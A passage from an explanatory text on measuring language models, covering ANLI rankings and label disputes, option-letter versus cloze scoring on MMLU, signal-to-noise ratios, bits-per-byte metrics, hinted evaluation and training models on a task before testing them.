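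| Model | ANLI average | Lead over next model | Standard error of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 2.7 | 1.4 or more |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% | | |

Four of the seven leads are significant, and all four stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 28 possible pairs, one of them narrowly. The other three are too small to establish an order. Grok's standard error is larger because it answered only the first 400 items per task. The test can therefore sort these models into several groups, although it could not rank seven sizes of GPT-3. The comparison does not show how far the leading models of 2026 are from the top of the scale, because its newest OpenAI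 model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and it includes no models from Anthropic or Google.

The groups do not reflect ability alone. Muse Glimmer scored only 67.2% on MNLI, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute to a bias toward one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the strongest answer bias of any model when they removed words from the items, scored 74.2%, while the much smaller OLMo 3 7B scored 88.8%. On 148 new items checked by people, and with answer bias corrected, Muse Glimmer scored 98.0%, DeepSeek 96.6% and OLMo 3 7B 94.6%. The low ANLI scores of Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek may therefore partly reflect how they respond to a one-word answer format. Grok was also the only model that reasoned before answering; the others had reasoning switched off or had no reasoning mode.

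Memorised answers probably do not explain the scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of the OLMo training data and found the texts of about 70% of the items in rounds 1 and 2, which is unsurprising for Wikipedia passages. They found only 1% to 4% of the longer statements. Madaan and colleagues also found no convincing sign that overlap with training data had raised ANLI scores.

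Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted every noun from the items and retested the models. The seven models that answer directly kept between 14% and 29% of their advantage over chance on ANLI, compared with 36% to 70% on MNLI. That would put their ANLI scores, originally 51% to 75%, between about 36% and 45%. On round 1, Muse Glimmer gave almost every item the same answer. ANLI had separated these models fairly well, but with the nouns deleted, some of them scored near chance.

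### How disputed labels limit the range

A model can also lose points because the label is wrong or because reasonable people disagree about it. Adversarial collection, like filtering, makes such items more common. The verifiers removed many of them, confirming only about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3.

After this check, people agreed on ANLI's labels about as often as on those of ordinary NLI datasets. Individual verifiers chose the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3, compared with 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MNLI. A typical verifier would therefore score about 85% on ANLI. A model could score higher, because each final label reflects the judgement of several people and a model could match their majority more often than one person does.

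An expert's count of faulty items suggests a higher limit. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a linguist spent several hundred hours on all 3,200 development items and disagreed with the label on 3.3% of the items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. In one of the disputed items, the text explains how to limbo, but the label for the statement "limbo is a type of dance" is neutral.

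Another 3% or so of items could reasonably have more than one label. For example, the label for the claim that a 2012 film is seven years old depends on when someone reads it. Items that rest on a debatable opinion were three times as common in round 3 as in round 1. These counts are approximate, since a second expert tagged 200 of the items and agreed with the first on the detailed categories only 75% of the time.

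A perfect reader who lost the points for all the wrongly labelled items and half of the ambiguous ones would score about 95% or 96%, some 17 points above Grok's 77.9%. With all 3,200 test items, the minimum detectable effect near the top of this range is about 2.4 points, so about seven more improvements of that size would fit in the gap.

Disputed labels matter more for weak models. The two example models from the earlier sections can answer 3% and 6% of the items without guessing, a difference of 36 items on a 1,200-item test. At the rates the expert found, about 60 of the 1,200 items would have a wrong or ambiguous label. These items need not favour either model, but they alone could change the models' order if one tends to choose "neutral" when a statement is unclear and the other does not.

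Stronger evidence of disagreement exists for other datasets. ChaosNLI collected 100 labels per item for about 1,500 items each from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI, a two-option test of choosing the better explanation for an event. According to Madaan and colleagues, the majority of the 100 people chose a different label from the original on 32% of the MNLI items, 25% of the SNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. These rates do not apply to ANLI, which ChaosNLI does not include and which had a different checking process. They also do not apply to MNLI and SNLI as a whole, because the selected items seem to be much harder than average.

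ChaosNLI shows that the choice of label can change a ranking. On its MNLI items, Mixtral 8x7B scored 4.1 points higher than the smaller Mistral 7B with the original labels and 1.7 points lower with the majority labels, though neither model's answers had changed. Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama was marked wrong on and found some ambiguity in every one. Nobody has collected 100 labels per item for ANLI, so the number of remaining errors on that test that involve ambiguous items is unknown.

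## Multiple-choice tests and the format of the answer

A model can know the answer to a multiple-choice question and still score at chance, because it may be unable to match the answer to its letter. MMLU is a well-documented case. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020, with 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, gave it to ten newly trained models. They averaged 25.9% when they had to choose a letter, and 37.5% on the same questions when the testers compared the probabilities of the answers' wording instead. (Lovish Madaan also led the 2024 study of ANLI in the previous section.)

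### One question scored both ways

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrates the two formats with a school science question about whether Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

In the option-letter format, the prompt contains the question, four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

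In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but not the list of options. The tester adds the text of each option separately, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice.

The table gives invented probabilities for a small model.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 31% | 0.2% |
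| B. iron | 24% | 3.0% |
| C. magma | 23% | 0.6% |
| D. quartz | 19% | 0.1% |

This model gets the question wrong in the option-letter format and right in the cloze format. The text probabilities are small because many other words could follow "Answer:", but only their order affects the result. The model assigns iron five times the probability of magma, so it has learned some relevant information. The option-letter format also requires it to match "iron" to its letter and produce that letter. It cannot yet do this, so a slightly higher probability for A determines its answer.

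In the cloze format, a longer answer is usually less probable because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Testers therefore often divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. They can also correct for unusual wording by comparing the answer's probability after the question with its probability after only the word "Answer:". Gu and colleagues recommend different corrections for different benchmarks, so two cloze scores for one model may not be comparable.

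Some questions also require the model to see the options. An option such as "none of the above" means nothing by itself. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which option best describes a renewable energy source, where the correct option is "Solar". Without the list, a model could reasonably give most of its probability to wind or water power.

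### Ten models that differed only in their seed

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, data and data order, and differed only in the random seed that set their starting parameters. The team saved each model at 21 points during training and tested all 210 copies on 13 benchmarks. The study covered more than 280 models in total, including other models of their own and 32 public ones.

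The MMLU average of 25.86% in the option-letter format is barely above chance. For a single model, the excess of 0.86 points is about 2.4 standard errors, and a model could produce it by mildly preferring a letter that is correct slightly more often than the others. The scores of the ten finished models had a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The scores of ten independent guessers would typically have a standard deviation of 0.37 points, and ten scores are too few to tell the two apart.

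In the cloze format, the ten models averaged 37.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. This is less than a third of the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.41 points. The spread can be this small because the models answered the same questions and evidently got mostly the same ones right. The standard error still describes the uncertainty in how such a model would score on new questions.

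The formats differed most in how well their scores tracked training. Kendall's tau between training time and score was 0.09 for the option-letter format and 0.95 for cloze. If no scores tied, the later of two checkpoints scored lower in about 45% of pairs with option letters and 2.5% of pairs with cloze. Someone using option-letter MMLU to check whether training was working would have learned almost nothing over 210 billion tokens of training, although the models were gaining knowledge that the same questions could detect in cloze format.

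Part of the cloze score may come from the wording of the options, since some are more probable than others even without the question. The score's steady rise during training doesn't rule this out, because a model also gets better at recognising plausible wording. Separating this effect from the ability to answer the question would require an answer-only baseline.

### Signal, noise and the chance level

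Madaan and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark, which is the average score of the ten finished models divided by the standard deviation of their scores. The ratio is 52 for option-letter MMLU and 303 for cloze MMLU. Most of the average score on option-letter MMLU is the 25 points that guessing would earn. Ten models that only guessed would have a higher expected ratio, about 68.

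Subtracting the chance level from the average before dividing gives a more useful figure. The table gives this figure for the ten tests with a published ratio. HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics) require written answers, so their chance level is zero.

| Test | Average score | Published ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance | Kendall's tau with training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
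| MMLU, option-letter | 25.9% | 52 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| AGIEval | 23.4% | 25 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.74 |
| COPA | 78.8% | 39 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 46 | 17 | 0.88 |
| SIQA | 46.7% | 92 | 26 | 0.66 |
| PIQA | 76.9% | 199 | 70 | 0.87 |
| MMLU, cloze | 37.5% | 303 | 101 | 0.95 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 608 | 391 | 0.99 |

The correction lowers the ratio for option-letter MMLU from 52 to 1.7 but leaves cloze MMLU at about 100. Option-letter MMLU looks nearly seven times as good as GSM8K by the published ratio, but less than a quarter as good by the corrected one. The corrected ratio also agrees better with how steadily scores rose during training. Its rank correlation with tau across the ten tests is 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the published ratio.

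Neither ratio measures directly how well a test separates different models, because the ten models were meant to be equally good. A high ratio means that a test gives such models nearly the same score. To rank models, a test must also give different scores to models that differ in ability. (Madaan and colleagues found higher ratios still for scores built from probabilities, but those need the same correction.)

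### Two methods from educational testing

Madaan and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise by choosing better items. Using the weaker 56 of 70 models, they calculated each item's discrimination, here meaning the correlation between models' results on that item and their overall scores. They then removed the items with the lowest discrimination, up to 20% of the total, and checked the effect on the 14 strongest models.

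The standard errors fell slightly and scores rose a little more steadily during training, but the estimated accuracy drifted. The main problem was that an item's discrimination among weak models was a poor predictor of its discrimination among strong ones. On ARC-Challenge, the two correlated at 0.29, compared with 0.52 when the team split the models at random. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.30, compared with 0.58. An item that every weak model gets wrong cannot discriminate among them, but it may still separate the strong models. IRT predicts this dependence on the group of test-takers.

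Madaan and colleagues then tested an existing method that uses item response theory (IRT) to pick 100 items to represent a whole benchmark. The average scores were fairly accurate, but the standard deviation across the ten seeds rose from 0.8 to 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge and from 0.2 to more than 2 on HellaSwag. Up to 12% of pairs among the 70 models changed order. They advise against using such subsets to compare models.

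This result is limited evidence against IRT. Any 100 items are noisier than the 1,165 or 10,042 they replace, and the selected items were compared with the full benchmarks, not with 100 items chosen at random. The result does show that careful selection could not make up for the lost items.

### When models learn to use the letters

The advantage of the cloze format disappears as models improve. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its option-letter score on MMLU jumped at about 800 billion tokens, and from then on it did better with letters than with cloze. Llama 3 70B, a fully trained public model, scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with cloze.

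Gu and colleagues saw the same change in OLMo-7B-0424, an open model, after about 400 billion training tokens. Its option-letter score was at chance until then, although its cloze score was already rising. Later the cloze score levelled off while the option-letter score kept rising.

Madaan and colleagues recommend cloze for comparing methods early in training, and argue that cloze scores still seem to predict later option-letter scores. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.92 between the two formats across 70 models. But those models ranged from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, and almost any two tests of knowledge would correlate strongly over such a range. A developer can't infer from this correlation whether a one-point lead in cloze after 200 billion tokens of training will later become a lead in the option-letter format.

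The different turning points suggest that the training data matter as well as the amount of training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's format or subject during training, such as adding question-and-answer data. They distinguish this practice, which they regard as legitimate or at least unavoidable, from training on the test questions themselves.

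They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. Their statistical model was

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*.

Here *r* is the chance level and *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Accuracy stays at *r* until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*, then rises linearly with slope *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

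On MMLU, newer models' advantage, *θ*, was about 7 points. The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and tested them again. The advantage fell to half a point, which was not significant. Older models gained far more from this training, and some rose from chance to more than ten points above it.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave the extra training only to older models, which then beat the same models without it by 8.6 points, a lead similar to the one newer models had. In the second, they changed the format of the tests. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the usual cloze format, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the options were lettered. Changing MMLU from lettered options to cloze reduced their lead to less than a point.

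Newer models had the same advantage on the lettered versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag as on MMLU, which simply memorising MMLU questions should not have given them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more. This conclusion applies to models up to 2024, compared at equal training computation. Models may still have been gaining knowledge, since developers were also using more computation.

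Practice also lowered the amount of training computation models needed to score above chance. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly the amount used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 6,400 practice questions, the threshold was 5.6 × 10²¹ operations. After 64,000, it was 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The threshold fell by a factor of 23, although the test questions were the same and the practice took little computation compared with the original training.

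Before this preparation, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so their ranking was uninformative and larger models seemed no better. Afterwards, their scores rose with compute much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did, though those families had looked better before. How far a model scores from chance therefore depends on its training on the format as well as on the difficulty of the questions.

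Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, recommend the same kind of preparation for checkpoints saved during training. It improved multiple-choice performance on all but one of their test datasets. The drawback is that the tester measures a version of the model with extra training instead of the original. The method therefore suits a developer who plans to train the model further anyway, but is much less suitable for someone who wants to use the model as it is, because for that person a failure to handle lettered options is a real weakness.

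### How the wrong options affect accuracy

A model that has learned the format, or takes the test in cloze format, can still improve without scoring higher. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the wrong options. Accuracy depends on whether the right answer is more probable than each wrong option, so it can't be determined from the probability of the right answer alone.

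Take the question about Earth's core again, in cloze format, with three more invented models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "iron" | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Probability of "magma" | 1.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Probability of "basalt" | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Probability of "quartz" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Share of "iron" among the four | 33% | 37.5% | 35% |
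| Choice | magma (wrong) | magma (wrong) | iron (right) |

The probability of the right answer triples from the small model to the medium one, and its share among the four options also rises. Accuracy stays at zero because "magma" also becomes more probable. The right answer is slightly less probable in the large model than in the medium one, but accuracy goes from zero to one because some of the probability has moved from "magma" to "basalt" and "quartz".

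On a four-option question, giving the correct option more than 50% of the probability guarantees a correct answer, and giving it less than 25% guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Weak models often give all the options similar probabilities, so many of their answers fall in this range.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. They tested many checkpoints from different stages of training on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and analysed each MMLU subject separately. For each question, they calculated how strongly models' scores correlated with the computation used to train them, at each step in the conversion from raw probability to accuracy.

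On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability among the options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the shares, did not restore the correlation lost by comparing the right answer with the wrong options. The correlations fell in the same order in 82% to 90% of cases across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations, depending on the type of correlation.

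These correlations are for single questions, and a right-or-wrong score for one question takes only two values, so it can hardly follow computation as closely as a probability does. The average over a thousand questions can still rise steadily, as ARC-Challenge accuracy did for Madaan's ten models. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that changes in the wrong options don't simply cancel in the average. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only on questions where one of them is close to the right answer. If larger models come to favour the same tempting mistakes on many questions, accuracy will stay flat however many questions the test has.

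The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, for example from the small to the medium model. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately, but leave open whether that would work.

### Comparisons that depend on the format

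Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models in both formats. With lettered options, the eight weakest models on ARC-Challenge scored near chance, so that version could not rank them. In the cloze format, the same eight models scored between 31.4% (Pythia-1B) and 49.7% (Falcon-7B) on the same 1,172 questions. The standard error of a cloze score was about 1.4 points, so the cloze scores could separate many of these models.

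Among stronger models, cloze can miss a difference that the option-letter format shows. The Hugging Face leaderboard, which used cloze, gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% on ARC-Challenge and Llama 3 8B 60.2%, a gap of less than half a standard error. The developer's option-letter scores were 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of about six standard errors. Both sources called the test "25-shot ARC-Challenge", meaning that the prompt contained 25 worked examples, so readers could not tell from the name that the scores were not comparable.

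Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and keeping the higher score. This raises the chance score only slightly. On ARC-Challenge, the better of two independent random attempts at the whole test would average 25.7% instead of 25%. But the resulting table mixes formats. StableLM2-1.6B scored 50.6% answering with letters, just ahead of Falcon-7B's 49.7% in the cloze format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues name StableLM 2 among the models whose developers rewrote training data to resemble question answering. Its narrow lead over a much larger model may be due more to practice with the format than to knowledge of science.

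The better format also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks, without worked examples. These are average scores on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Chance | Option-letter | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 60.3% | 78.0% |
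| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Models that could use option letters well on MMLU scored only about nine points above chance when answering with letters on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cloze format suits HellaSwag's task of choosing an ending, because language models are mainly trained to predict continuations. Worked examples narrowed the gap between formats but usually did not close it. A near-chance HellaSwag score in option-letter format is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks common sense, even if the model handles lettered options elsewhere.

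For small models, the format of the answer can reverse a comparison. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight models below 2 billion parameters with compressed copies of themselves. In one of the tests, HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one. A 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B scored 9.8 points higher than the original when they used the average log-probability per token of each answer. When they used the total log-probability instead, the gain was 0.8 points and not significant. With lettered options, the copy scored 13.6 points lower than the original, or 7.3 points lower when they averaged over both orders of the options.

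The two models and the 2,000 questions were the same each time, and three of the four differences were significant. A significance test takes the scoring method as given, so it can't detect whether a difference depends on that method. Across 64 such comparisons, the changes measured with letters and with cloze had a rank correlation of 0.10. If noise were the only reason the two methods disagreed, the correlation could have been about 0.77.

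Shuffling the options removes only part of the problem. Some of the models answered by position. SmolLM2-135M, for example, scored 97.5% on HaluEval when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. But even when Abbas and colleagues put every option in every position and averaged the results, the changes in score hardly correlated with the changes in cloze scores.

A compromise would be to list the options in the prompt and then score their full text. A user suggested this to the team behind the FineWeb training dataset, which had switched to cloze MMLU, in a discussion on the dataset's page (jordane95, *MMLU evaluation setting*). The team replied that it had tried this and found it generally worse than either standard format.

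### Near chance and near the ceiling in 2026

Many small models still score near chance on MMLU when they answer with an option letter, as do larger models early in training. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, in which the Abu Dhabi research institute TII announced a competition to design better tests for early training, compared models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. TII found that MMLU results were essentially random below about 1 billion parameters, and informative for larger models only after enough training. HellaSwag gave smooth results that separated the models even at small sizes and early in training.

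The limit of 1 billion parameters is only a rough guide. Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B fell to chance on lettered questions from ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has fewer than half as many parameters as TinyLlama, did better with letters than with cloze. Some models of this size can therefore use the letters, though Qwen2.5-0.5B may not score well above chance on MMLU, which is harder than ARC-Easy.

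The leading models have the opposite problem, as they score too high on MMLU for it to separate them well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), they meet or exceed the human level on the test. The harder MMLU-Pro, with more than 12,000 questions, separated strong models better for a while. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro.

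By early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place. Ten of them scored between 87.0% and 87.8%. If their answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two of their scores would be about 0.4 points, so even the highest and lowest of the ten would not differ significantly. A paired comparison might separate a few of them, but most models next to each other in the ranking were tied or 0.1 points apart.

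Faulty questions may limit the scores further. Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 31% for a set of five MMLU subjects. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as faulty. If so, the share in the whole test would be much lower, though even a few per cent would matter when the leading scores are this close.

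## Measures that separate models when accuracy does not

Models that score near chance may still differ in the probabilities they give to correct answers, how well they use a hint, or how much they improve with training on the task. Measuring these differences can produce a clear ranking, though not always the same one that accuracy would give on an easier test.

### Scoring the probability of the right answer

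A continuous metric is a score built from the probabilities a model assigns instead of a count of right answers. The most common one for small models is bits per byte. The tester shows the model the question, takes the probability *P* that it gives to the text of the right answer, and calculates

bits per byte = −log₂ *P* / *B*,

where *B* is the length of the answer in bytes (one per letter in plain English). Lower is better. Dividing by length stops long answers from counting more than short ones, and every question adds to the score, including those the model gets wrong.

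In the previous section's question about Earth's core, the small, medium and large models gave "iron" probabilities of 1.0%, 3.0% and 2.8%, or 1.66, 1.26 and 1.29 bits per byte. Bits per byte shows the improvement from small to medium, which accuracy did not. But because it leaves out the wrong options, it also puts the medium model slightly ahead of the large one, the only model that chose iron.

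*Signal and Noise* tested whether such measures help developers choose between models. It defines noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, divided by their mean. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's mean score. In the signal-to-noise ratio, dividing both by a mean roughly cancels the points that models earn by guessing. Those points had inflated the ratio that Madaan and colleagues published.

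Variation between checkpoints can be measured without extra training. To check that it can stand in for other kinds of noise, the team trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their starting parameters or the order of their training data. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also had scores that varied more between these models (*R*² was 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order).

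Developers often train small models on several text collections, then train a large model on the collection that gives the best score. This works only if the collections rank in the same order for large models. *Signal and Noise* used models trained on 25 collections and measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that rank in the same order for small models and 1-billion-parameter models. Two unrelated rankings of 25 collections would agree on 50% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

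The study covers 30 benchmarks. Signal alone and noise alone said little about a benchmark's decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. The team then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte. The table gives the results when 150-million-parameter models predicted the order of the 1-billion-parameter models. (Minerva MATH, like GSM8K, is a mathematics test with written answers.)

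| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
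| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

With the usual scores, small models predicted the order of large models on SocialIQA, GSM8K and Minerva MATH no better than chance. Using bits per byte instead raised decision accuracy, the rate at which small models predict that order correctly, on 90% of the benchmarks. However, these figures compare each measure with itself, so they show that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte, not which large model will answer more questions correctly.

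The team also tried dropping noisy parts of a test. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The first 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than all 57, and using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, using only six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Faulty questions may cause some of the noise. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, though, and ten or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Dropping subjects narrows what the test covers, and a subset that suits one group of models may not suit another, as Madaan and colleagues found with single items.

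Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints helped slightly. It raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 tests, scored in bits per byte, but changed it by less than two points for most single tests. Averaging removes only the variation between checkpoints. The error from the choice of questions remains, and a model that guesses at every checkpoint still has an average accuracy near chance.

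### Predicting accuracy from small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether likelihood in small models predicts accuracy in large ones. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They aimed to predict how the collections would rank by the largest models' accuracy, averaged over the seeds. On ten multiple-choice tests in cloze format, ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of pairs of collections correctly.

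Scoring the small models by the probability they gave the right answer, instead of by accuracy, made some tests predictable with much less computation. For MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, decision accuracy passed 80% with 0.01% of the computation needed for the target models. Both programming tests were nearly useless at that scale when scored by problems solved.

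The advantage appeared on five of the ten multiple-choice tests, and only for weak models. Once the small models had used more than about a tenth of the target's computation, accuracy tended to predict better. By then the models presumably scored far enough above chance for accuracy to be informative, and its sensitivity to the wrong options had become useful.

On two mathematics tests, GSM8K and Minerva MATH, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer did not predict the accuracy of large models. Decision accuracy rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also scored the large models by probability. The big gains for these tests in the table above are therefore gains in predicting likelihood, and there is no evidence that they carry over to solving problems. Accuracy may be a poor target here, because the large models, with 1 billion parameters, solve so few of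 these problems that their order by accuracy could be mostly noise.

*Olmo 3* turns these findings into a procedure. It tests 25 small models and 70 public ones, whose training computation ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations, to find the scale at which each test begins to show differences between models and the scale at which it levels off. It then uses a suite of tests scored in bits per byte for experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and the ordinary scores for the final training run.

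They also calculated signal-to-noise ratios from the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model and ten outside models that used similar training compute. Based on these ratios, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets, dropped some tests, and reported CruxEval, a test of code understanding, separately to keep its noise out of the programming average. They did not use four other tests, including MMLU-Pro, to make these decisions. Holding tests back matters because a team that keeps choosing the measures on which its own models vary least could end up with a suite that fits only those models.

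All three projects come largely from the Allen Institute for AI, and the first two use the same 25 collections, so they are not independent evidence. They also compare models that differ mainly in size and training text.

### Giving the models part of the solution

Another approach keeps the questions but makes them easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the model part of a worked solution before it answers. With truncation, the model sees only the first part, such as the first 40% of the words. With masking, it sees the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out.

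For AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the researchers had a leading model write ten correct solutions per problem. A model then rewrote each solution to stop before the answer. A check found that only six of the 2,360 rewritten solutions still revealed the answer. The researchers used hints mainly to forecast scores. They fitted a curve to small models' scores at eleven hint levels and used its value at no hint to predict a large model's score. This cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

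Researchers tried to rank two groups of nearly tied models: seven that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on 60 AIME problems, and another seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on 176 HLE questions. To establish the true order, they had each model attempt every AIME problem 4,096 times and every HLE question 1,024 times without hints. A single attempt per problem would give very little information about the order. On AIME, even the best of the seven would solve only about half a problem on average, so most of them would tie at zero.

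In the hinted version, each model made one attempt per problem, with hint levels from 10% to 100% spread evenly over the problems. Compared with one attempt without hints, truncation raised Kendall's tau with the true order by 0.33 on AIME and by 0.27 on HLE. Matching those results without hints took about five attempts per problem on AIME and six on HLE. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran any additional attempts without hints and gradually gave those more weight, because more attempts do not reduce a bias in the hinted score.

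Such a bias does occur. With masking, the hinted ranking on AIME was no better than a ranking from one ordinary attempt, because some model families gained more from the hints than others. With truncation, agreement on AIME was highest when models saw 70% of the solution and fell sharply when they saw all of it, which makes the task closer to reading than to mathematics.

These tests require written answers, so a model that knows nothing scores zero, and the researchers deliberately left out HLE's multiple-choice questions. Ordinary attempts would distinguish models even less well on a test where they can guess. Separating a model that knows 0.1% of the answers from one that knows 0.8% takes about 1,400 written answers, but about 108,000 answers on a four-option test. Hints could therefore save more effort on multiple-choice tests, because easier items help most when guessing hides the difference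 between models.

But hints would also be harder to design. A model could choose the option that shares the most words with the visible part of the solution, without following the argument. In NLI, a few words of explanation would often give away the label. The ranking without hints would be a poor standard for judging the hinted ranking, since thousands of attempts would measure a preference for "neutral" as precisely as they measure ability. If a hinted version of ANLI's third round ranked RoBERTa above BERT, the disagreement with the original ranking could count in favour of the hinted version.

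### Training every model on the task first

The previous section showed that some models score higher on multiple-choice tests because their developers gave them more practice with such questions. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same practice. They tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including ANLI, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ. Before each test, they trained the model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

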